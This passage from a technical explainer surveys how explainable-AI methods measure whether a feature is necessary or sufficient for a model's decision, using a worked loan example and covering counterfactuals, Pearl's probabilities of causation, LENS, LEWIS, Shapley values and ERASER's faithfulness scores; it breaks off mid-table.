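Sufficiency of a feature = (number found when every feature may change − number found when that feature must stay the same) / (n × N)

If the search finds a counterfactual whenever one exists, and we request one per decision, the loan model gives these scores:

| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A's guarantor | 0 | 1 |
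| A's high income | 0 | 0 |
| A's low debt | 0 | 0 |
| B's high debt | 1 | 0 |
| B's lack of a guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| B's high income | 0 | 0 |

A's income scores zero on both measures, just like B's, even though A's income and debt together guarantee the loan. Scores for single features miss this combined effect. The formulas also work for sets of features, but someone then has to choose which sets to test.

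Mothilal and colleagues took 200 test inputs from each of three data sets on income and credit. They generated counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which searches for several varied counterfactuals at once.

On the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest had a necessity score above 50%, and many scored below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced counterfactuals almost every time. This comparison is uneven because it changes one feature in the first case and 17 in the second. But even changing the top three together didn't always produce the requested number of counterfactuals.

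The sufficiency scores were near zero on both the German credit and Adult income data. The search could nearly always change the decision while the top feature stayed the same, and holding the top three fixed made little difference. One feature is rarely enough to guarantee a decision against every possible change to the others, so these scores don't show that the top features are unimportant.

On loans from LendingClub, LIME ranked the grade that the company gives each loan as the most important feature for 98% of the inputs, and SHAP did so for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature produced a counterfactual almost every time when the researchers requested only one, but the necessity score fell quickly when they requested more. The fall is partly due to the formula, because a grade with seven levels has only six other values and a yes-or-no feature has only one. Changing either feature alone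 can't produce eight different counterfactuals, however necessary the feature is.

Necessity mostly fell with rank, so the rankings did contain some information about it. One exception was a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the triage nurse's rating of urgency.

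Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often they changed in the counterfactuals. For 98% of the inputs in the German credit data, DiCE's top two features were those LIME ranked 13th and 18th. The researchers attribute such differences partly to counterfactual searches being designed to find necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to favour sufficient ones. That can't be the whole reason, because LIME and SHAP scores also differed from each other, and were almost uncorrelated for the hospital model.

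*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) reuses the scores on models that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. Its sufficiency score is the share of cases with the opposite outcome that change to the target outcome when given the feature value in question. This is close to Pearl's "probability of sufficiency". If we weight the three kinds of rejected applicant equally, a guarantor scores 1 and a high income scores 1/3, so this version assigns income some sufficiency.

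Chowdhury and colleagues expect a robust explanation to match both the ranking of features by necessity and the ranking by sufficiency. LIME and SHAP didn't always do so on the drilling data, but the standard is questionable. A's guarantor is the only feature sufficient for the approval by itself, yet it isn't necessary at all, so a method that correctly ranked it first would fail the test.

### The objection to the adapted definition

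Chockler and Halpern object that Mothilal and colleagues changed the necessity condition. Halpern requires some feature in the explanation to belong to an actual cause, and that cause may also include features outside the explanation. Mothilal and colleagues require the explanation to contain a whole actual cause in every context where it applies. Chockler and Halpern prove that, for image classifiers, this stricter condition implies Halpern's.

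They illustrate the difference with a classifier that outputs 1 if any of three pixels is on. Pixel 1 being on is enough for that output, so by Halpern's definition it is an explanation, and so is either of the other pixels being on. But in an image where all three are on, changing the output requires switching off all three. The actual cause therefore consists of all three pixels, and by the stricter definition the only explanation is that all three are on.

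The same happens with more realistic images. A network might recognize a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each is a reasonable explanation of the label "cat", but under the stricter definition, only all three combined count as an explanation.

In the loan model, {guarantor} does not count as an explanation of A's approval under the stricter condition, but {high income, guarantor} does. The guarantor is enough for approval without the high income, which is included only because A would have had to lack both features to be denied the loan.

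This objection depends on other features keeping their actual values during the test, as in Halpern's modified definition. Mothilal and colleagues' formal definition lets them change, as the 2005 definition does, but omits the safeguard, so a single pixel would count as a cause. Chockler and Halpern treat this as an oversight. The objection does apply to the scores, because they use the but-for test. A low necessity score may therefore simply mean that other features were enough to produce the same decision.

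Chockler and Halpern also use Halpern's definition to explain why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan. Tumours are so rare that almost any pixel has a high β for "no tumour". A single pixel can also have a high α, if changing it along with others would make the classifier detect a tumour, but one pixel hardly explains why the scan is clear.

They solve this by taking the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring both scores to be very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely sites. The definition stays the same, but the result again depends on the choice of reference distribution.

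### Changing a file and changing a life

All the tests so far change an entry in an applicant's file. In real life, changing one fact about a person often changes others. Suppose another bank's model gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of income, adds 10 points for a university degree, and approves the loan if the total is at least 60. An applicant earns $40,000 without a degree and would earn $15,000 more with one.

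| Change | Income | Degree | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | no | 40 | reject |
| Enter "degree" in the file | $40,000 | yes | 50 | reject |
| Suppose the person had a degree | $55,000 | yes | 65 | approve |

The second row tests a claim about the model and shows that, given the recorded income, the lack of a degree was not necessary for the rejection. The third row tests a claim about the world, and in this case the lack of a degree was necessary. Calculating this result requires an equation for income, which here is income = base + 15 × degree. We infer from the applicant's actual income that the base is 40, set degree to 1, and recalculate income and then the decision.

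If the bank removed the degree from the model and approved everyone who earns at least $55,000, no explanation of the model could mention education, even though the person would have got the loan if they had had a degree.

A change that leads to approval when made only in an applicant's file can also fail when the applicant makes it in real life. Changing the debt in applicant B's file from high to low leads to approval. But if B leaves a well-paid job and uses the severance pay to clear the debt, B then has a low income, low debt and no guarantor, and the model rejects the application again.

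Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, similarly distinguish two views of XAI. On the narrow view, it explains how a model works. On the broad view, it can also help explain what in the world produces the patterns the model uses. The same output from LIME can serve either purpose, but they argue that explanations of the world should be testable in the way scientific explanations are.

### Sufficiency when one feature affects another

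Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, defines necessity and sufficiency for people who want to act on an explanation. His example is a bank that approves a loan when

income + 5 × savings > 225,000.

An applicant's savings equal 30% of their income plus an initial deposit. Everyone with savings above 1,000,000 also rents a safety deposit box. All box owners therefore get loans, which makes "has a safety deposit box" a perfect anchor even though renting a box won't get anyone a loan.

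Beckers separates three kinds of sufficiency:

- X = x is **weakly sufficient** if setting X to x produces the outcome in every context when nobody intervenes on anything else.
- It is **directly sufficient** if it produces the outcome whatever values the other variables take.
- It is **strongly sufficient** along a set N if it produces the outcome whatever happens to the variables outside N, as long as nobody interferes with those in N. X = x must itself determine the values of everything in N.

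Sufficient reasons use direct sufficiency. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for a loan, since five times that amount exceeds 225,000. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are only weakly sufficient. They normally lead to savings of 40,000 and a loan. But an applicant told that these two figures are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan.

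Beckers therefore wants an explanation to specify which variables must be left alone. The bank could tell this applicant that the income and deposit are enough as long as the savings stay untouched. The savings are then part of N, and the explanation is strongly sufficient.

The same problem affects counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is refused a loan. To get it, the applicant would need an income above 100,000 if the savings stayed at 25,000, but only above 85,000 if the savings rose with income. The lower figure is more useful, but only if the applicant knows that it assumes the extra savings. A counterfactual explanation, as Beckers defines it, specifies both what is held fixed, here the initial deposit, and what must be left to change as it normally would, here the savings.

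He also defines X = x rather than x′ as an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation and replacing x with x′ would not give an equally good or better explanation. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive. But having no fire would also have been sufficient, even without sprinklers, so the fire didn't cause the building to survive.

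Under this definition, as in the 2005 version, A's income, debt and guarantor are each a cause of the approval. The guarantor alone is a minimal sufficient explanation, and income and debt together are another. None of the three can be replaced by its opposite.

Redundant causes also matter for discrimination. In another of Beckers's examples, Billy rejects every religious candidate for a job and Cindy rejects every non-religious one. A religious candidate would also have been rejected if they had been non-religious, so religion fails the but-for test, and a definition of fairness based on that test detects no unfairness. Under Beckers's definition, the candidate's religion is a cause of the rejection, through Billy. It is also a cause under Halpern's modified definition, because if we hold fixed that Cindy didn't reject the candidate, they would have got the job had they been non-religious.

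Beckers proves that if no input affects another, his three kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are the corresponding kinds of counterfactual dependence. He regards this as a serious limitation of methods that assume independent inputs, because a person's circumstances are rarely independent. The assumption is harmless for a question about the model alone, because whoever runs the model can set each input separately, even if income and savings always change together in real life.

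### Do counterfactuals show causes or correlations?

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Sam Baron argued that changing a system's inputs and observing its outputs reveals only correlations. He imagined a bank telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was too low. He wrote that the bank could say with confidence only that income and credit score are correlated.

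This objection is too strong if the claim is about the model. Changing Sara's income in the file and running the system again is an intervention, not an observation, so if the score changes, the change in recorded income caused it.

Later that year, Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, reached the more favourable conclusion that counterfactuals always give genuine causal information about a model. He was responding to a review in which Yu-Liang Chou and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations might capture spurious correlations. Baron used the philosopher James Woodward's definition, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed. A counterfactual that changes one input and flips the decision clearly identifies such a cause. If it changes several inputs, Baron treats them as a single variable.

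The grouping needs a restriction. Suppose a counterfactual for B changes the debt to low and also removes the red sticker, which the model ignores. The two changes together flip the decision, so the sticker is part of a cause by Baron's definition. A minimality condition like Halpern's would exclude the sticker. Searching for the closest counterfactual usually excludes it too.

Counterfactuals can still leave out causes, and Baron points out that a dishonest bank could exploit this by choosing a distance measure that treats any change of race as very large. He proposes giving people two lists, one containing every cause of the decision and the other containing practical changes they could make. He admits that nobody has shown it is feasible to compute the first list.

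*Position* makes a much stronger demand, arguing that XAI needs the true causal model of whatever system a question is about. It offers two theorems. The first is that the true model is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions. This follows from the definition of a structural causal model, whose equations and context probabilities determine the result of every observation, intervention and counterfactual.

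According to the second theorem, the true model is also necessary, because any other model gets at least one of the six questions wrong. But the paper assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models, which is nearly the same claim. The theorem also doesn't specify which question the other model gets wrong, so a bank with a mistaken theory of how education affects income could still explain correctly why its software rejected B.

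The paper partly concedes this. It presents the true causal model as an ideal that researchers can rarely reach, and accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases. It also distinguishes the causal model of the world from that of the trained system. Baron makes the same distinction, noting that Beckers is mainly concerned with the world, whereas Baron's own argument is about the machine-learning model. Some philosophers doubt that a mathematical function has causes at all, but the bank can test how B's recorded debt affects the decision without settling that question, because it has the function and can run it on any file.

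## Measuring degrees of necessity and sufficiency

In the loan model with two outcomes, high income is neither necessary nor sufficient for approval, but it helps. To measure how much, researchers replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. They define this probability in several ways, often under the same names, and the definitions give different results even for this simple model. The examples below assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely unless stated otherwise.

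### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Judea Pearl defined three such probabilities in 1999. Write x for the presence of a cause and y for the outcome, x′ and y′ for their absence, and y_x for "y would occur if someone set the cause to x". As Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give them, the definitions are:

- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(y′_{x′} | x, y), the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.
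- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(y_x | x′, y′), the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** PNS = P(y_x, y′_{x′}), the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

Each probability is calculated over a different group of applicants. The model approves three kinds of applicant with a high income. Only the kind with low debt and no guarantor would be rejected if their income were low, so the PN of high income is 1/3. The model rejects two kinds of applicant with a low income, and only the kind with low debt would be approved if their income were high, so the PS is 1/2. Across all eight kinds, income changes the decision only for the two with low debt and no guarantor, so the PNS is 1/4.

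For a guarantor, the PN is 3/4, because one in four applicants with a guarantor also has a high income and low debt. The PS is 1 and the PNS is 3/4. The three quantities are connected by

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS,

which for income gives 3/8 · 1/3 + 2/8 · 1/2 = 1/4.

### Estimating them from data

Anyone who can run the model can calculate these numbers by running it twice on each file. Someone who has only the bank's records sees one income and one decision for each applicant, not the decision the other income would have led to. Tian and Pearl show that the numbers can still be calculated from such records under two assumptions.

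Under exogeneity, or no confounding, the approval rate among people with a high income equals the rate that would result from giving everyone a high income, and likewise for a low income. Under monotonicity, the cause never prevents the outcome. If both hold, then

PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) and PS = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y′|x′).

The approval rate is 3/4 with a high income and 1/2 with a low one, so these formulas give 1/3 and 1/2, as before.

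Without monotonicity, the same two rates only place the PN of high income between 1/3 and 2/3. A perverse model would reach the upper limit if it treated high-income applicants as before but approved low-income applicants only if they had high debt. The approval rates would be the same, but two of the three kinds of approved high-income applicant would be rejected if their income were low.

If exogeneity fails, the formula for PN can be badly wrong. Take the clerk who puts a red sticker, which the model ignores, on every file without a guarantor. The approval rate is 1 without a sticker and 1/4 with one, so the formula says that the missing sticker has a PN of 3/4. Tian and Pearl's corrected formula, which still assumes monotonicity, is

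PN = [P(y) − P(y_{x′})] / P(x, y).

Finding P(y_{x′}), the approval rate if every file had a sticker, requires an experiment. That rate is 5/8, the same as the overall approval rate, so the PN is zero.

Courts have used a similar calculation to decide whether an exposure caused a disease, often requiring the disease to be more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Without confounding, PN is at least 1 minus the reciprocal of the ratio of these two rates, so a ratio above 2 means the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the disease. The requirement is conservative because PN can also exceed one half at lower ratios if the exposure protects some people.

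*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by using incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the analysis with explicit formulas for causes and outcomes that have more than two values, such as a bank's decision to refuse a loan, offer a standard loan, or offer a premium loan.

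### Precision and recall

Watson and colleagues use the same names for simpler quantities. For a factor c and a decision y, their probability of sufficiency is P(y | c), the share of cases with the factor that get the decision. Their probability of necessity is P(c | y), the share of cases with the decision that have the factor. These are the precision and recall, respectively, of the factor as a predictor of the decision.

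| Measure | Guarantor | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, Pearl | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Necessity, Watson and colleagues | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Sufficiency, Pearl | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sufficiency, Watson and colleagues | 1 | 3/4 |

The two measures can differ by much more. If only 5% of applicants have a guarantor, Pearl's necessity for a guarantor is still 3/4, because three in four of the people who have one would be rejected without it. But Watson and colleagues' measure falls from 80% to 17%, because most approved applicants now qualify through income and debt. A bank can use Pearl's measure to estimate what would happen if guarantors withdrew, and Watson and colleagues' measure to find what share of its approvals involve a guarantor.

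The two definitions of necessity start from different forms of the conditional "if guarantor, then approved". Watson and colleagues use the converse, "if approved, then guarantor", while Pearl's definition is closer to the inverse, "if no guarantor, then rejected". Watson and colleagues regard Pearl's version as a second kind of sufficiency, in which the factor's absence is sufficient for the opposite decision. In their view, a factor is necessary to the extent that it covers the ways of reaching the decision, and Pearl has no measure of that.

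However, their definition can overstate necessity. If every applicant has signed the application form, the signature has a necessity of 1 even if the model ignores it. The measure is informative only if the context includes enough cases without the factor.

### LENS

Watson and colleagues built a method on these definitions called LENS, short for Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency. The user supplies the model, a context (the distribution of cases to test), a list of candidate factors, and an order of preference among them, such as smaller sets of features before larger ones. To explain applicant A's approval by comparison with the three kinds of rejected applicant, LENS could proceed like this:

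1. Create test cases by copying some of A's features into a rejected applicant's file. There are eight sets of features to copy and three files, which makes 24 cases.
2. Go through the sets in order of preference, skipping any that contains a set already accepted.
3. Accept a set if the share of its cases that the model approves reaches a threshold τ. If this share is only an estimate from a sample, accept the set only if a statistical test supports it.
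4. Calculate how many of all the approved cases received at least one accepted set. This share is the cumulative necessity.

Copying A's guarantor, or A's income and debt together, gets all three applicants approved. Copying A's income alone works only for the applicant who already has low debt. With τ = 0.9, LENS therefore accepts {guarantor} and {high income, low debt}. The model approves 17 of the 24 cases, and 15 of those received an accepted set, so the cumulative necessity is 15/17, or 88%. Lowering τ to 0.3 would accept each feature by itself and raise the cumulative necessity to 100%. Users can adjust τ to trade sufficiency against cumulative necessity.

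Watson and colleagues prove that LENS, given the exact probabilities, finds all the minimal factors and no others. They also prove that several other methods measure sufficiency as they define it. An anchor's precision is the probability that its rule is sufficient for the original decision. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that is sufficient, with probability at least τ, for the opposite decision. Shapley values average the sufficiency that a feature adds to different sets of other features.

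### How LENS compares with other methods

Watson and colleagues used LENS and Anchors to search for rules with a precision of at least 0.9 for 100 inputs from the German credit data. Anchors missed the threshold on 14% of the inputs, while LENS met it on all of them. By default, Anchors guarantees the threshold with 90% probability, so its failure rate is not far above the 10% that the guarantee allows.

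They also compared LENS with SHAP, which ranks features by estimated Shapley values, on credit applications and spam emails. For every set size from one to nine features, the best set LENS found was more sufficient than SHAP's top-ranked features. This is expected because LENS chooses its sets by the same measure, but it shows that the features with the highest Shapley values are not always the ones that together best guarantee a decision.

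On short film reviews, LENS revealed model weaknesses that Anchors did not. A model correctly rated "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors returned a rule containing six of the seven words, which suggests that the rating depended on nearly the whole sentence. LENS found that "choose" or "even" alone was enough for a negative rating when the other words were replaced with the unknown-word token, and that replacing any one of four words made the rating positive.

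One experiment compared LENS with DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals, on 50 people from the Adult income data. LENS found smaller changes for the vast majority of people, and DiCE never found a minimal option that LENS had missed. The two methods also differ in what counts as variety. DiCE may offer "age 91 and retired" and "age 44 and a teacher" as two options, while LENS treats both as changes to age and occupation and reports only the smallest.

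The last experiment allowed for features that affect each other. The model had denied a 23-year-old man with a skilled job credit to buy a radio or television. When LENS treated the features as independent, one option was to be 65 and own a home, which scored 4.23 on the distance scale. When it used an assumed causal model of how the features affect each other, being 24 was an option by itself and scored 0.07, because a change in age could also change his job, housing and savings.

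This example shows how causal assumptions change the advice, but the applicant couldn't rely on that advice. Watson and colleagues set τ to zero here, so an option could appear on the list even if it rarely led to approval. They also used an illustrative causal model rather than one they had estimated.

LENS checks every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added, so it can't handle the individual pixels of an image. For emails, Watson and colleagues first reduced the text to about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. They defend this limit by arguing that people can't make much use of explanations with many parts. But grouping features can hide which one matters, such as the word in the subject line that made the model label an email as spam.

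### LEWIS and the dispute over causal readings

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) introduces LEWIS, a system based on Pearl's definitions that can score a feature for one person, a subgroup or everyone. In the paper's loan examples, one feature has a sufficiency score of 28%, which means that a rejected applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval with a different value of that feature. Another feature has a necessity score of 53%.

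The model gives a definite answer for every file, so such a chance reflects uncertainty about the person. Changing one fact about someone may change others, and the data don't fully determine how. LEWIS calculates an exact score if a causal diagram of the features allows it, and otherwise gives bounds on it. In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, Anadiotis reran the experiments and reproduced most of the results fully, with a few numerical differences that did not affect the conclusions.

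Watson and colleagues say that Galhotra and colleagues call non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading", and object that such uses are common and legitimate and that their own framework allows logical, probabilistic and causal readings. However, Galhotra and colleagues make a narrower claim, applying the phrase to methods that use correlations to assign responsibility for a decision and to methods that explain a simpler substitute for the model.

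The red sticker example partly supports both sides. Under Watson and colleagues' definitions, a missing sticker in the bank's files has the same degrees of sufficiency and necessity as a guarantor. These numbers help someone predict decisions from the outside of a folder, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what the model responds to. Assigning stickers at random in the test cases removes the false credit without changing the formula, so whether the numbers measure causal influence depends entirely on how the test cases are generated.

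### Shapley values as averaged sufficiency

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. In XAI, the players are features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. For a yes-or-no model and an approved applicant, v(S) is therefore the probability that S is sufficient for approval. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

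φⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain j. This is the average amount that j adds if one fixes the features one by one in a random order.

For applicant A, v starts at 5/8 with no features fixed. It rises to 3/4 with only the income or only the debt fixed, and is 1 for every other set. The guarantor adds 3/8 if it comes first, 1/4 if it comes second, and nothing if it comes last. Averaging over all orders gives:

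| A's feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| High income | 1/12 |
| Low debt | 1/12 |
| Guarantor | 5/24 |

The values add up to 3/8, the difference between A's approval probability of 1 and the average approval rate of 5/8. They correctly rank the guarantor first, but don't show that the guarantor is enough for approval by itself, or that A's income and debt are enough only together.

A model with no such routes can produce the same three numbers. For example, it could give everyone a score of 1/4 and add 1/6 for a high income, 1/6 for low debt and 5/12 for a guarantor. A would then score 1, the average would be 5/8, and A's Shapley values would again be 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24. Losing any one feature would lower A's score in this model but not in the loan model. Watson and colleagues, citing earlier critics, note that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about what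 a model does.

The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a more serious criticism. They constructed classifiers for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. They use the logical standard of relevance, under which a feature is relevant only if it belongs to a sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision.

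A small lending rule reproduces the problem. A bank lends $30,000 to anyone with a guarantor. Without one, it lends $40,000 to people with a high income and nothing to people with a low income. Someone with both a high income and a guarantor gets $30,000. The guarantor alone guarantees this amount, and changing the income makes no difference. If all four combinations are equally likely, the payoffs are:

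| Features fixed | Average loan |
|---|---|
| None | $25,000 |
| Guarantor | $30,000 |
| High income | $35,000 |
| Both | $30,000 |

The guarantor adds $5,000 if it comes first and subtracts $5,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. High income adds $10,000 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $5,000. High income therefore gets all the credit, even though it had no effect on this person's loan.

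The Shapley values correctly explain why this person got $5,000 more than the average applicant, since learning about the high income does raise the expected loan. But people who read the values as measures of what determined the decision will still be misled. Marques-Silva and colleagues have since proposed keeping the Shapley formula and changing the payoff to 1 if the fixed features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The guarantor in the lending example then gets 1 and the income 0, while A's values become 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for income and debt. A feature outside every sufficient reason always gets zero. However, calculating this payoff requires a check over every possible input, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

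### Trading one criterion against the other

Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure both criteria as distances between average outputs. A set of features is sufficient if fixing it keeps the average output close to the original output. It is necessary if removing it, while fixing everything else, brings the average output close to the baseline, which is the average with nothing fixed. They then look for a small set that minimizes

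α · (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) · (necessity gap),

where α is between 0 and 1. For A, the baseline is 5/8, and α = 1/2 gives:

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {guarantor} | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| {high income, low debt} | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| {high income, guarantor} | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| {low debt, guarantor} | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both of A's sufficient reasons have a large necessity gap, because the remaining features are enough for approval. If the explanation is limited to two features, the best choices are the two pairs that include the guarantor, which are A's contrastive reasons. Bharti and colleagues prove that minimizing this total with α = 1/2 also maximizes a lower bound on a Shapley value in a game where the two players are the chosen set and everything outside it.

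This kind of necessity requires the model's output to return to its baseline when the features are removed, which can be stricter or weaker than requiring the decision to change. Removing B's high debt and lack of a guarantor raises the approval rate from 0 to 3/4. The set still has a necessity gap of 1/8 because B's high income remains fixed and keeps the rate above the baseline of 5/8.

Bharti and colleagues tested the approach on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every area. A doctor who saw only a sufficient set could miss a second haemorrhage. In one scan, masking the necessary set lowered the network's output to about 0.64, the same as its output for an average image. Because that is above one half, the output would still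 indicate that bleeding is more likely than not.

Another network judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The mouth was sufficient for this judgment but not necessary, because when a program kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth, the new mouth also smiled. The necessary set also included features such as dimples and eyes. When the program replaced the whole set, about half of the generated faces no longer smiled.

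On both kinds of image, standard attribution methods often found sufficient sets but not small necessary ones. The comparison favours the new method because it optimizes the measures used in the test. Its results also depend on the reference distribution, and Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for choosing one.

### Regions of inputs

Most of these methods explain one decision by listing some of its features. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, instead look for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that inputs in A lead to outputs in B and inputs outside A do not. Their method, SNRE, draws the boundary of A as a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse, and learns which features to use. It adjusts both regions to increase a score that they call PNS:

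(share of inputs in A with outputs in B) × (share of inputs outside A with outputs outside B).

The new score samples people with the cause separately from people without it, whereas Pearl's PNS compares the same person with and without the cause. In the loan model, both scores are 3/4 for having a guarantor. For high income, the new score is 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, while Pearl's PNS is 1/4. The difference matters most for irrelevant features. If the bank tossed a coin for each applicant and ignored the result, "heads" would score 5/8 · 3/8, or about 0.23, while Pearl's PNS would be zero.

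Chen and colleagues compared SNRE with 17 other methods on data the explanations had not been fitted to:

| Data set | SNRE | Best other method | LEWIS | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Give Me Some Credit (late payment) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Phishing websites | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| German credit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

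SNRE came first on all four, though only narrowly on two. LENS and LEWIS don't produce regions, so Chen and colleagues drew a box around typical values of the features each method selected. Their low scores partly measure those boxes and are little evidence of how good the methods are. The best of the other methods were rule learners, which define regions themselves.

A developer can use a region to see how a model's behaviour changes with further training. The region is less useful to B, because a curved boundary involving several features is hard to turn into a reason for one rejection.

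### Time series

In a long recording, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), several stretches may carry the same information, so an explanation can pick one the model does not need. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects heart attacks mainly from a raised segment in some ECG leads. The opposite leads often show a matching dip. Keeping either pattern might preserve the diagnosis, but the diagnosis changes only when the raised segment is removed.

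They define their own versions of the two probabilities. Let M be the selected part of the recording. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that keeping only M preserves the prediction, given that removing M changes it. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing M changes the prediction, given that keeping only M preserves it. Random values replace whatever is removed.

These definitions give odd results when causes are redundant. Removing A's guarantor never changes the approval, because A's income and debt remain. The guarantor's probability of necessity is therefore zero, as expected, but its probability of sufficiency is undefined, because the condition in the definition never holds. Its sufficiency is 1 under the other definitions.

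The TimePNS method works in two stages. It first learns to select a short part of the recording that preserves the prediction, and it learns a model of hidden factors that could have produced the recording and how they influence one another over time. It then changes the hidden factors one at a time, carries the effects forward, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, and uses these falls to revise the selection. Changing hidden factors rather than individual readings is meant to avoid recordings that could never occur, but how well it does so depends on the quality of the learned model.

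Ma and colleagues tested TimePNS on three artificial data sets in which they knew which stretches determined the answer. It had the best overall score for ranking those stretches on all three. On one data set, it scored 0.75 and the next best method scored 0.69. Its selections on that data set were precise, but they included a smaller share of the relevant points than those of several other methods.

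In one epilepsy recording, TimePNS and two earlier methods each selected half of the time steps, and each selection was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the half selected by TimePNS lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.74, compared with 0.001 for TimeX, one of the earlier methods. Ma and colleagues say TimePNS's main limitation is the computation needed to run so many interventions.

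## Scoring explanations by deleting and keeping parts of the input

Running many interventions for each input, as TimePNS does, is too slow for comparing explanation methods over thousands of texts, so researchers usually run two quick tests instead. They keep only the words the explanation cites in one test, delete only those words in the other, and record how far the model's score falls each time. These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior on the input.

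DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these tests into standard scores for text classifiers. They collected seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, and called any such selection, by a person or a program, a "rationale". Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. With the class held fixed,

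sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

A faithful rationale should have a low sufficiency score, because the cited words alone preserve the model's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting them greatly reduces it. Comprehensiveness measures necessity and, by these formulas, equals the sufficiency score of the words the rationale leaves out.

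### How the scores depart from the strict criteria

Strict sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible change to the other words. The sufficiency score tests only one change, deleting them all, so it has the same weakness as other tests with a fixed baseline.

The scores measure changes in the model's confidence, not in its decision. Suppose a model calls a review positive if its score is above 0.5. If deleting words lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40 but the decision stays the same. If deleting words lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45, comprehensiveness is only 0.10 but the decision is reversed.

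Neither score requires the rationale to be minimal. A rationale that contains the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the rationale's length. For methods that rank words by importance, they average each score over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

These were their averages for one model on film reviews, along with a measure of how well each ranking matched the words that people had marked:

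| Ranking method | Match with human rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which the model uses internally to combine words, matched people's choices best. LIME did better on both faithfulness scores but matched people's choices hardly better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues presented the scores as a starting point and said the best way to measure faithfulness was an open question.

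### Two rationales for one film review

Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.95 for "positive". The review contains "I loved every minute" near the beginning and "I'd happily watch it again" at the end. Rationale A is the phrase "loved every minute", and rationale B is the two words "loved" and "happily".

| | Score with only the rationale | Score without the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
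|---|---|---|---|---|
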